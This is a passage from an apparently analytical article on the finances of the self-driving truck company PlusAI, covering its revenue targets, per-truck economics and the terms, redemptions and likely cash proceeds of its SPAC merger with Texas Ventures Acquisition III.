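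| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 37 | 52 | 51 | 56 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 16 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Total operating expenses | 54 | 70 | 71 | 77 |
| HyperFoundry revenue target | – | – | 40 to 50 | 50 to 100 |
| Revenue target minus expenses | – | – | −31 to −21 | −27 to +23 |

PlusAI describes its 2026 cash flow as "approaching breakeven" and specifies in a footnote that this assumes revenue at the top of its range. Even with that revenue, it would fall $21 million short of breakeven, a gap equal to about 30% of its expenses. If it earned nothing beyond the Traton contract, it would fall $46 million short.

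To earn $40 million to $50 million in 2026, PlusAI needed another $15 million to $25 million from HyperFoundry beyond the Traton contract. It had still signed only that contract when it prepared the investor presentation, which uses share prices from 18 August.

The target may also have become easier to meet. In April PlusAI was aiming for $40 million to $50 million in revenue for the full year. In September Heavy Duty Trucking described the same amount as a target for "contracted revenue". PlusAI could meet the September target by signing a contract in December and doing the work in 2027. The change may just be loose wording, since the presentation also compares the figure with other companies' expected revenue.

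That comparison puts PlusAI's $40 million to $50 million against about $15 million for a competitor, apparently Aurora, and $9.5 million for Kodiak. It makes PlusAI look better than it should, because PlusAI's money comes from selling data and is little evidence of whether fleets will pay for SuperDrive.

PlusAI would need $77 million in revenue in 2027, about three times the Traton contract, to cover its forecast expenses. That figure is close to the middle of its target range but excludes any extra cost of supplying the data. If that cost took 15% of revenue, PlusAI would need about $91 million. SuperDrive is unlikely to add much revenue in its launch year. PlusAI expects roughly $40,000 a year from each truck, so 100 trucks running all year would bring in about $4 million.

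Positive cash flow in 2027 is therefore possible, but only if PlusAI quickly finds several customers for HyperFoundry, or one very large one. PlusAI calls the revenue "recurring and repeatable" because it expects customers to buy more data. Traton may buy more, but it has already received what it ordered under the first contract, and PlusAI has published nothing that commits Traton to another.

PlusAI cites an outside estimate that the market for self-driving vehicle data platforms will grow from $4.5 billion in 2025 to $12.2 billion in 2032. On that path, its target of $50 million to $100 million would be a modest share of the 2027 market, about 1% to 2%, though a large market doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy from PlusAI.

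PlusAI is more cautious in the same presentation's list of risks, where it expects "continuing losses for the foreseeable future". A company can lose money and still have positive cash flow, for example when customers pay in advance, but it can't rely on that for long. PlusAI also found material weaknesses in its financial controls for 2024 and 2025, which means its checks could have missed a significant error in its accounts.

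PlusAI expects to spend $148 million over 2026 and 2027. Its revenue forecasts for the two years add up to between $90 million and $150 million. If the Traton contract were its only source of revenue, investors would have to cover $123 million, not counting interest on any loans or the costs of a merger. Early in 2026, Liu estimated that the company needed about $300 million to break even, De Lombaerde reported. That would cover about four years of expenses at the level forecast for 2026 and 2027, even with no revenue. In April, PlusAI presented a much shorter path to breaking even, probably mainly because of HyperFoundry.

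### Driver-as-a-Service: one truck for one year

PlusAI's larger ambition is Driver-as-a-Service, in which a fleet buys a SuperDrive truck from a truck maker and pays the maker a fee for every mile the truck drives itself. The maker passes part of the fee to PlusAI.

PlusAI's example starts with the number of self-driven miles:

7,560 hours × 42 miles per hour × 75% = 238,140 miles a year

PlusAI rounds this to 240,000. At $0.85 a mile, the fleet would pay about $204,000. PlusAI expects to receive about $40,000 of that, or 17 cents a mile, and the truck maker would keep about $160,000. These figures are PlusAI's estimates, not contract prices.

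A human driver costs an average of $1.03 a mile, according to industry figures that PlusAI cites, so a fleet paying the $0.85 fee would save 18 cents a mile, or about 8% of the average operating cost of $2.34. PlusAI says self-driving can cut a truck's operating costs by more than 40%, but that figure includes the savings on driver pay without subtracting the fee.

PlusAI estimates that a fleet's annual profit per truck would rise from about $18,000 to more than $84,000. Roughly three-quarters of that increase would come from driving each truck more miles. On the 86,000 miles that a human-driven truck covers in a year, a saving of 18 cents a mile is worth only about $15,500.

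To cover those miles, a truck would have to run 7,560 hours a year, or almost 21 hours every day. That leaves a little over three hours a day for loading, refueling, inspections, repairs and bad weather. The assumption is less extreme if the average speed of 42 miles per hour already allows for some stops, which is plausible for a truck that can drive at 65. But the fleet would still need enough freight to fill the truck, and warehouses willing to load it at night.

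The 75% figure is also unclear. PlusAI defines it as the share of miles that the truck drives itself. By that definition, the truck would cover about 318,000 miles, and people would drive nearly 80,000 of them, almost a full year's work for an ordinary truck. But PlusAI's chart shows the truck's total mileage as 240,000. If the chart is right, the 75% may instead be the share of available hours that the truck spends driving. The difference matters to fleet managers because, under the first definition, each truck would need almost one human driver.

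At about four 600-mile runs a week, the truck in the Texas trial would cover roughly 125,000 miles a year, about half of what PlusAI assumes. A trial isn't meant to use a truck as hard as possible, but half the assumed mileage is a reasonable case to test. At that level, 120,000 miles a year, the fleet would pay $102,000, and PlusAI would receive about $20,000 if its share stayed the same.

### From one truck to $1 billion a year

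PlusAI estimates that SuperDrive could bring in more than $1 billion a year. It multiplies $40,000 by 25,000 trucks, the number it projects for 2031. The result changes in proportion to both the mileage and the number of trucks:

| Trucks on the road | PlusAI's revenue at 240,000 miles per truck | PlusAI's revenue at 120,000 miles per truck |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 5,000 | $200 million | $100 million |

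Finding buyers for the 25,000 trucks in PlusAI's projection is harder than building them. Truck makers could easily build the required average of 5,000 a year from 2027 to 2031, since Traton alone delivered 305,500 vehicles in 2025. Aurora's best-known order, which isn't binding, is for 500 trucks, so PlusAI's projection would take fifty orders of that size. PlusAI also has to finish its safety case and launch on time before any of those trucks can earn money.

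But PlusAI doesn't need $1 billion to survive. It expects long-term gross margins of at least 85%, so supplying the software would cost no more than 15% of revenue. At that margin, about 2,300 trucks would cover its forecast expenses for 2027, or about 4,500 if each drove half as many miles. Even the smallest result in the table would be enough, as long as PlusAI's other expenses didn't grow much. It is less clear from the table how much investors should pay now for the chance of the larger results.

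The price per mile could also fall. If Aurora, Kodiak and PlusAI all offer driverless trucks on the same routes, fleets will be able to bargain, and PlusAI's share of the fee would probably fall too.

### Selling software or controlling the trucks

PlusAI could have tried to keep more of the $204,000. In its presentation, it compares its plan with an "autonomous freight network", in which the software developer also handles logistics and operations. Such a company can keep more of the money saved on drivers, but it has higher costs and may compete with truck makers.

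At an 85% gross margin, PlusAI would make about $34,000 per truck before its other expenses. A company that collected the whole $204,000 would make more per truck unless running the service was so expensive that its own margin fell below 17%.

The stronger argument for PlusAI's plan is that it requires less money than owning the trucks. At a hypothetical price of $250,000 per driverless truck, a developer would need $250 million to buy 1,000. That is more than three times PlusAI's forecast expenses for 2027, and PlusAI has struggled to raise that much.

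Truck makers have a reason to cooperate, because $160,000 a year from each truck would give them steady income after the sale. They would have to pay for remote assistance and other support out of that income. They might also sell fewer trucks, since one truck driving 240,000 miles a year does the work of nearly three ordinary ones, although it would wear out sooner.

PlusAI's competitors only partly fit the freight network model, because Aurora's and Kodiak's customers also buy or own driverless trucks. Control over timing is the more important difference. Aurora takes on more work and expense by having Roush fit its equipment, but it can collect revenue and driving experience earlier than PlusAI, which has to wait for the factories.

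### Dependence on Traton

Traton is HyperFoundry's only announced customer. It is also the parent of International, whose truck PlusAI uses in Texas and whose factories PlusAI needs for the 2027 launch. PlusAI warns investors that it expects a few customers to provide much of its revenue, and that truck makers may delay or reduce their investment in self-driving trucks.

Traton has alternatives to PlusAI. It works with Applied Intuition, and fleets can already get an International truck with Aurora's software. PlusAI has other partners, but they probably couldn't replace International quickly. Iveco's fleet trials are in Europe, where the rules are stricter, and Hyundai's project involves hydrogen fuel cell trucks, a small part of the market.

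If International postponed the launch by a year, PlusAI would have to cover roughly another $77 million in expenses without significant revenue from SuperDrive. It would need to get that money from investors or from HyperFoundry, whose only known customer is International's parent company.

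## September to December 2026: the merger agreement with Texas Ventures III

On 3 September 2026 PlusAI announced a merger agreement with its third SPAC, Texas Ventures Acquisition III. The agreement set PlusAI's pre-money equity value at $800 million, a third less than in the Churchill deal. Unlike the Churchill deal, it included money from outside investors, who committed about $61.5 million, mostly as a loan. PlusAI would receive this money at closing regardless of how many shareholders redeemed their shares.

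Coverage of the announcement focused on the $300 million that the merger could provide, a figure Trucking Dive reported by counting the committed money and the $236 million in the SPAC's trust. Bloomberg News' *Self-driving firm PlusAI to go public via Yorkville SPAC merger* (2026) and Heavy Duty Trucking both gave the figure as "up to" $300 million, since PlusAI would get that much only if nobody redeemed their shares. In its investor presentation, PlusAI assumed that shareholders would redeem 57.6% of the public shares, leaving $100 million in the trust. By 19 October they had redeemed 78.7%, and they will get another chance to redeem when they vote on the merger.

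### The price and the earnout

At $10 a share, PlusAI's owners would get 80 million shares in the merged company, compared with about 120 million in the Churchill deal. But the Churchill agreement had 15 million earnout shares, while the new deal's Form S-4 allows for up to 63 million, according to Equibles' *Texas Ventures Acquisition III Corp · Documents*, a list of the SPAC's filings with short summaries.

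Reports in September put the new earnout at 70 million shares, 7 million more than in the S-4 summary. The companies may have changed the terms, or the extra shares may be for people other than the "eligible PlusAI securityholders", the only group the summary covers.

PlusAI's owners have accepted a lower price at closing than in the Churchill deal, but they could make up the difference if the stock does well. If it reached every price target, they would have 143 million shares, worth $1.43 billion at $10 each. They could have received 135 million shares in the Churchill deal, worth $1.35 billion at the same share price.

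Based on the number of shares left after October's redemptions, a full earnout would shrink the other shareholders' percentage of the company by about 39%. They might not mind much if the stock had already risen a lot by then.

The merged company would have three classes of stock, and the SPAC's public shareholders would receive Class A shares. Companies often use several classes to give founders or other insiders more votes per share.

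### The convertible notes

Most of the committed money comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders may turn into shares. The notes have a face value of $63.9 million, but the investors would pay $57.5 million for them, so PlusAI would owe $6.4 million more than it received, before any interest. The note investors would also get warrants. The remaining $4 million or so would buy ordinary shares at $10 each.

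The notes initially convert at $12 a share. An investor who pays $9 million for notes with a face value of $10 million could convert them into

$10 million ÷ $12 = 833,333 shares

at an effective price of

$9 million ÷ 833,333 = $10.80 a share.

That is close to the $10.63 a share that public shareholders could have taken in cash in October. But the note investor is better protected, because if the stock stays below $12, the investor can keep the notes and ask for $10 million back. The notes are unsecured, so noteholders couldn't seize particular assets if PlusAI failed, but they would rank ahead of shareholders.

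PlusAI calls the $12 conversion price "initial", which suggests that it can change. The notes would convert into 5.3 million shares at $12, or 10.7 million if the price fell to $6.

In its tables, PlusAI treats all the notes as already converted, so the debt doesn't appear there. If the stock never rises above $12 and the conversion price doesn't change, the lenders will probably want their money back. PlusAI would then have to repay $63.9 million, which is most of what it spends in a year.

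The committed money comes from existing PlusAI investors, affiliates of the SPAC and new institutions. In April, PlusAI said its existing investors had committed to its next fundraising. This may be that round, now raised as part of the SPAC merger.

The merger agreement requires at least $40 million in cash at closing. PlusAI says the committed financing is enough to meet this condition, according to SiliconANGLE. PlusAI must be counting the cash before expenses, because the companies expect to spend about $25 million on the deal, which would leave only $36.5 million. If the condition applied after expenses, PlusAI would need another $3.5 million from the trust or elsewhere.

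So the merger could close even if redemptions emptied the trust. Redemptions probably wouldn't let PlusAI walk away under this condition, although they could have under the $100 million minimum in the original Churchill agreement.

### Yorkville as sponsor and lender

The SPAC no longer belongs to Texas Ventures, the technology investment firm that created it. Texas Ventures was looking for an industrial technology company when it took the SPAC public in April 2025, selling 20 million units of one share and half a warrant at $10 each, according to Renaissance Capital's *Industrial tech SPAC Texas Ventures Acquisition III prices $200 million IPO* (2025). Further sales brought the total to 22.5 million public shares.

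Five months later, an affiliate of the investment firm Yorkville Advisors bought the sponsor's 7.5 million founder shares and 4.7 million private warrants for $7.4 million, as Reuters' *Texas Ventures Acquisition III Corp. Announces Transfer of Control* (2025) reported. The SPAC's directors and officers all resigned, and Yorkville's president, Mark Angelo, became chairman, according to Fintool's *Recent press releases and 8-K filings for TVA*.

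Yorkville is also one of the investors in PlusAI's new financing. It sponsors and runs the SPAC that negotiated PlusAI's price on behalf of the public shareholders, and as a lender it would have a claim on the merged company that ranks ahead of theirs.

The table shows what $100 in each kind of investment would be worth after the merger at three share prices. For public shares, the $100 is the cash a shareholder gave up by not redeeming at $10.63.

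| Share price after the merger | $100 in founder shares | $100 in convertible notes | $100 in public shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $507 | $111 | $47 |
| $10 | $1,014 | $111 | $94 |
| $15 | $1,520 | $139 | $141 |

The founder shares column attributes the whole $7.4 million purchase price to the shares and none of it to the private warrants that came with them. The notes column excludes interest and warrants, and assumes that the conversion price stays at $12 and that PlusAI can repay what it owes. Repayment is least certain in the $5 row.

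Yorkville would make money on its founder shares at any price above about 99 cents. At $5 a share, a public shareholder would have lost more than half the cash they could have taken, while Yorkville's founder shares would be worth $37.5 million. PlusAI warns investors that the sponsor and some of the SPAC's directors have different interests from other shareholders.

All sponsors have cheap founder shares, and most public investors know it. The lending here is unusual. A sponsor that puts new money into the target has some reason to check that the business can survive. How reassuring this is depends on how much of the $57.5 million is Yorkville's own, because a small loan would do little to offset the incentive from the founder shares.

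Yorkville could also provide more money after a listing, since financing listed companies is its main business. PlusAI's presentation names four of Yorkville's recent investments, the largest of which is "up to $5B". These figures are the maximum available under each arrangement, so the companies may have received much less. PlusAI's calculation of the deal's proceeds excludes any later funding from Yorkville.

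### The October redemptions

Texas Ventures III originally had until 24 October 2026 to complete a merger. In August it reported substantial doubt about its ability to continue as a going concern, partly because that deadline was less than a year away. It filed the Form S-4 on 9 October, 15 days before the deadline, which left no realistic chance of completing the merger in time.

Texas Ventures III called a meeting for 19 October and asked shareholders to extend its deadline for completing a merger to 24 July 2027. They agreed, but Equibles reports that holders of 17,699,488 of the 22.5 million public shares redeemed them at about $10.63 each, withdrawing $188.2 million. That left about $51 million in trust for the remaining 4,800,512 shares.

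The share price had given some warning. It was $10.59 on 14 October, according to MarketBeat's *Texas Ventures Acquisition III (TVA) News Today*, or 4 cents less than shareholders got by redeeming. Investors had known the merger terms for six weeks and, as with Churchill, were paying nothing extra for the chance to own part of PlusAI.

Few investors stayed in after October, although anyone keen on PlusAI could have done so and still redeemed later if the deal went badly. Redeeming in October doesn't prove that an investor disliked PlusAI, because some funds buy SPAC shares only for the interest and redeem at the first opportunity.

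Even the investors who stayed may not want PlusAI shares. Yorkville's sponsor company has to add $145,000 to the trust for each month it extends the deadline. Shareholders deciding whether to redeem couldn't know how much this would be worth to them, because it depended on how many others redeemed. It came to 3 cents a month for each of the 4.8 million public shares that remained, but would have been less than a cent if all 22.5 million had stayed.

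The trust also earns interest, and its cash per share rose from about $10.42 at the end of March to $10.63 in mid-October, or about 3.7% a year. The deposits add roughly another 3.4%. A shareholder can therefore earn about 7% a year by waiting, with the right to redeem before the merger closes. This gives shareholders good reason to hold their shares until the vote and then redeem them for cash.

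The stock closed at $10.66 on 27 October, about a cent below the estimated cash behind each share, including October's deposit and interest, so investors were still paying nothing for PlusAI.

Angelo probably owns some of the remaining shares. He bought 125,000 shares in June at $10.48 each, bringing his holding to 1,050,000, according to InsiderTrades' *Texas Ventures Acquisition III (NASDAQ:TVA) Director Purchases $1,310,000.00 in Stock*. If he kept them all, he has about 22% of the public shares and about $11 million of the money in the trust. SPAC directors usually agree not to redeem their shares, so his portion may be more likely than the rest to stay in the trust.

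The redemptions have made the merger vote much easier to win. PortfolioSavvy lists a 28% stake for Yorkville's sponsor company in February. Now that most of the public shares are gone, the founder shares alone make up 61% of the SPAC, or about 70% with Angelo's shares. If a simple majority is enough, Yorkville can approve the merger without anyone else's votes.

### How much cash would PlusAI receive?

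The table below starts with the headline figure and ends with the case in which every remaining public shareholder redeems. Dollar amounts and share counts are in millions. New shares are those that would go to anyone other than PlusAI's existing owners, assuming the notes convert at $12. The calculation excludes warrants, earnout shares, unvested awards, and any existing PlusAI cash or debt.

| | Trust cash | Committed money | Left after $25 million of costs | New shares | Cash per new share | PlusAI owners' stake |
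|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redemptions | 236 | 61.5 | 272.5 | 35.7 | $7.63 | 69% |
| Investor presentation | 100 | 60 | 135 | 23.1 | $5.84 | 78% |
| After October's redemptions | 51 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 18.0 | $4.86 | 82% |
| All remaining shares redeemed | 0 | 61.5 | 36.5 | 13.2 | $2.76 | 86% |

October's redemptions left PlusAI with at most $87.5 million after costs, unless it finds new investors. That is less than a third of the headline figure of $300 million and about $47 million less than PlusAI assumed in its presentation. Not counting revenue, $87.5 million would cover nearly 14 months of expenses at the level forecast for 2027.

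If everyone else redeems too, PlusAI would have $36.5 million, enough for less than six months. If Angelo keeps his shares, it would have about $48 million. The actual amount will probably be near the bottom of the table. At the 90% redemption rate typical of 2026, 2.25 million of the original public shares would remain, and PlusAI would receive about $60 million after costs.

The estimated $25 million in costs matters more as the trust shrinks. It was about 8% of the headline amount but is 41% of the money PlusAI can count on. About $9 million of it is probably the commission that the SPAC's IPO underwriters agreed to defer until a merger, which edgar.tools lists on the SPAC's balance sheet at the end of 2025. PlusAI might negotiate some of these fees down, as companies sometimes do after heavy redemptions.

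This money would be expensive for PlusAI. In the last row, its owners give up 14% of the company for $36.5 million, and more than half of the new shares go to Yorkville as founder shares. A private investor putting in the same amount at the full $800 million valuation would have received only about 4.4%.

But PlusAI may not have found that investor. The buyers of the notes expect to be able to sell any shares they receive on conversion, because the company is about to be listed. Without the listing, they might have asked for a lower valuation or not invested at all. Once listed, PlusAI could also sell more shares to the public, although a company with less than a year's money would have to do so quickly, and other investors would know it.

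Public and private warrants could eventually bring in more cash. The public still holds the roughly 11.25 million warrants that came with the units, more than twice the number of public shares left. Exercising all the public warrants at $11.50 would raise about $129 million, but few companies that recently went public through SPACs have traded above that price.

### Is $800 million a low price?

PlusAI advertises its valuation as a discount to those of other self-driving truck companies. Its chart compares their market values in August with PlusAI's expected value of about $1.0 billion after the merger. One competitor, evidently Aurora, was worth $13.4 billion. The other two appear to have been worth about $1.3 billion and $0.8 billion. They are probably Kodiak and Einride, since the chart's notes mention a foreign company's registration statement from June.

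The discount therefore depends mostly on the comparison with Aurora. PlusAI would be worth somewhat less than one of the smaller companies and more than the other. Aurora and Kodiak are both ahead of PlusAI in driverless freight, and that alone would justify a lower price than theirs.

All three competitors had also fallen in value from their highs for the year. Aurora had lost about a quarter of its value, and the combined value of the two smaller companies had dropped from $5.1 billion to $2.1 billion. By August investors were paying much less for companies of PlusAI's size than at the start of the year, when its price might have looked like a bargain.

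The $1.0 billion figure includes cash that PlusAI no longer expects to get. Enterprise value, which subtracts net cash, is a better comparison. It was $896 million in the presentation, and it stays within a few million dollars of that at $10 a share even if everyone redeems, because redemptions remove shares and cash together. The $10 price is an assumption, and investors may not pay it. In the last row of the cash table, the merged company would be worth $932 million at that price, with only $36.5 million in new cash.

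May Mobility, which develops self-driving taxis, agreed on 16 September to merge with the SPAC ACP Holdings at an enterprise value of about $1.4 billion, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *May Mobility agrees $1.4B SPAC deal, bets on asset-light robotaxi model*. Like PlusAI, May Mobility presents itself as a company that doesn't need to own expensive fleets.

| | PlusAI and Texas Ventures III | May Mobility and ACP Holdings |
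|---|---|---|
| Enterprise value | $896 million | about $1.4 billion |
| Trust when announced | $236 million | up to $217 million |
| Committed financing | $61.5 million | $120 million |
| Highest possible total before costs | about $298 million | $337 million |
| Total before costs if everyone redeems | $61.5 million | $120 million |

The maximum totals are fairly close, but May Mobility has almost twice as much money that redemptions can't reduce. It got that commitment at a higher valuation, two weeks after PlusAI's announcement. Investors were willing to finance self-driving companies through SPACs that month, so market conditions can't fully explain why PlusAI raised so little. However, the two companies sell to different customers, and May Mobility's merger hadn't closed either when these terms came out.

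### Can the merger close in 2026?

PlusAI was aiming to close the merger by the end of the year, according to a MarketBeat headline. That now looks unlikely. With the usual 20-day notice period, the SEC would have to declare the Form S-4 effective by 11 December for a vote on 31 December.

Deloitte estimates that a first response takes 27 days, so SEC staff would have sent comments around 5 November. PlusAI would then have had about five weeks to answer them, amend the filing and deal with any further questions. The SEC took 115 days to clear the Churchill filing, including a 43-day government shutdown. At the same pace, clearance would come on 1 February 2027. Subtracting the whole shutdown would move it to 20 December, still too late for a vote this year. The staff have seen much of PlusAI's business before, which could save time, but the notes and Yorkville's role are new.

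The filings that Equibles lists up to 21 October include no amended S-4 and no date for a merger vote. Any SEC comments would still be private.

October's deposit extended the SPAC's deadline to 24 November. As of 6 December, the merger is therefore still possible only if Yorkville's sponsor company made the next payment, which would have extended the deadline to 24 December. The sponsor had a strong incentive to pay, because the payment was only $145,000 and liquidation would make worthless the founder shares that cost it most of $7.4 million. October's payment was a loan to the SPAC, so Yorkville may get these deposits back if the merger closes.

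Nine monthly payments totaling $1.305 million would keep the SPAC going until 24 July 2027. PlusAI would need to hold the vote sooner to avoid the accounting problem that probably delayed its last merger, because shareholders will need audited accounts for 2026 if the vote slips well into 2027. Bryant Park, who now holds the finance job Steve Spinner had in January, would have to produce those accounts while fixing the weaknesses in PlusAI's financial controls.

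Even a vote early in the new year would probably require third-quarter figures in an amended S-4. The figures would show how much cash PlusAI has left and whether it has earned anything from HyperFoundry beyond the $25 million from Traton.
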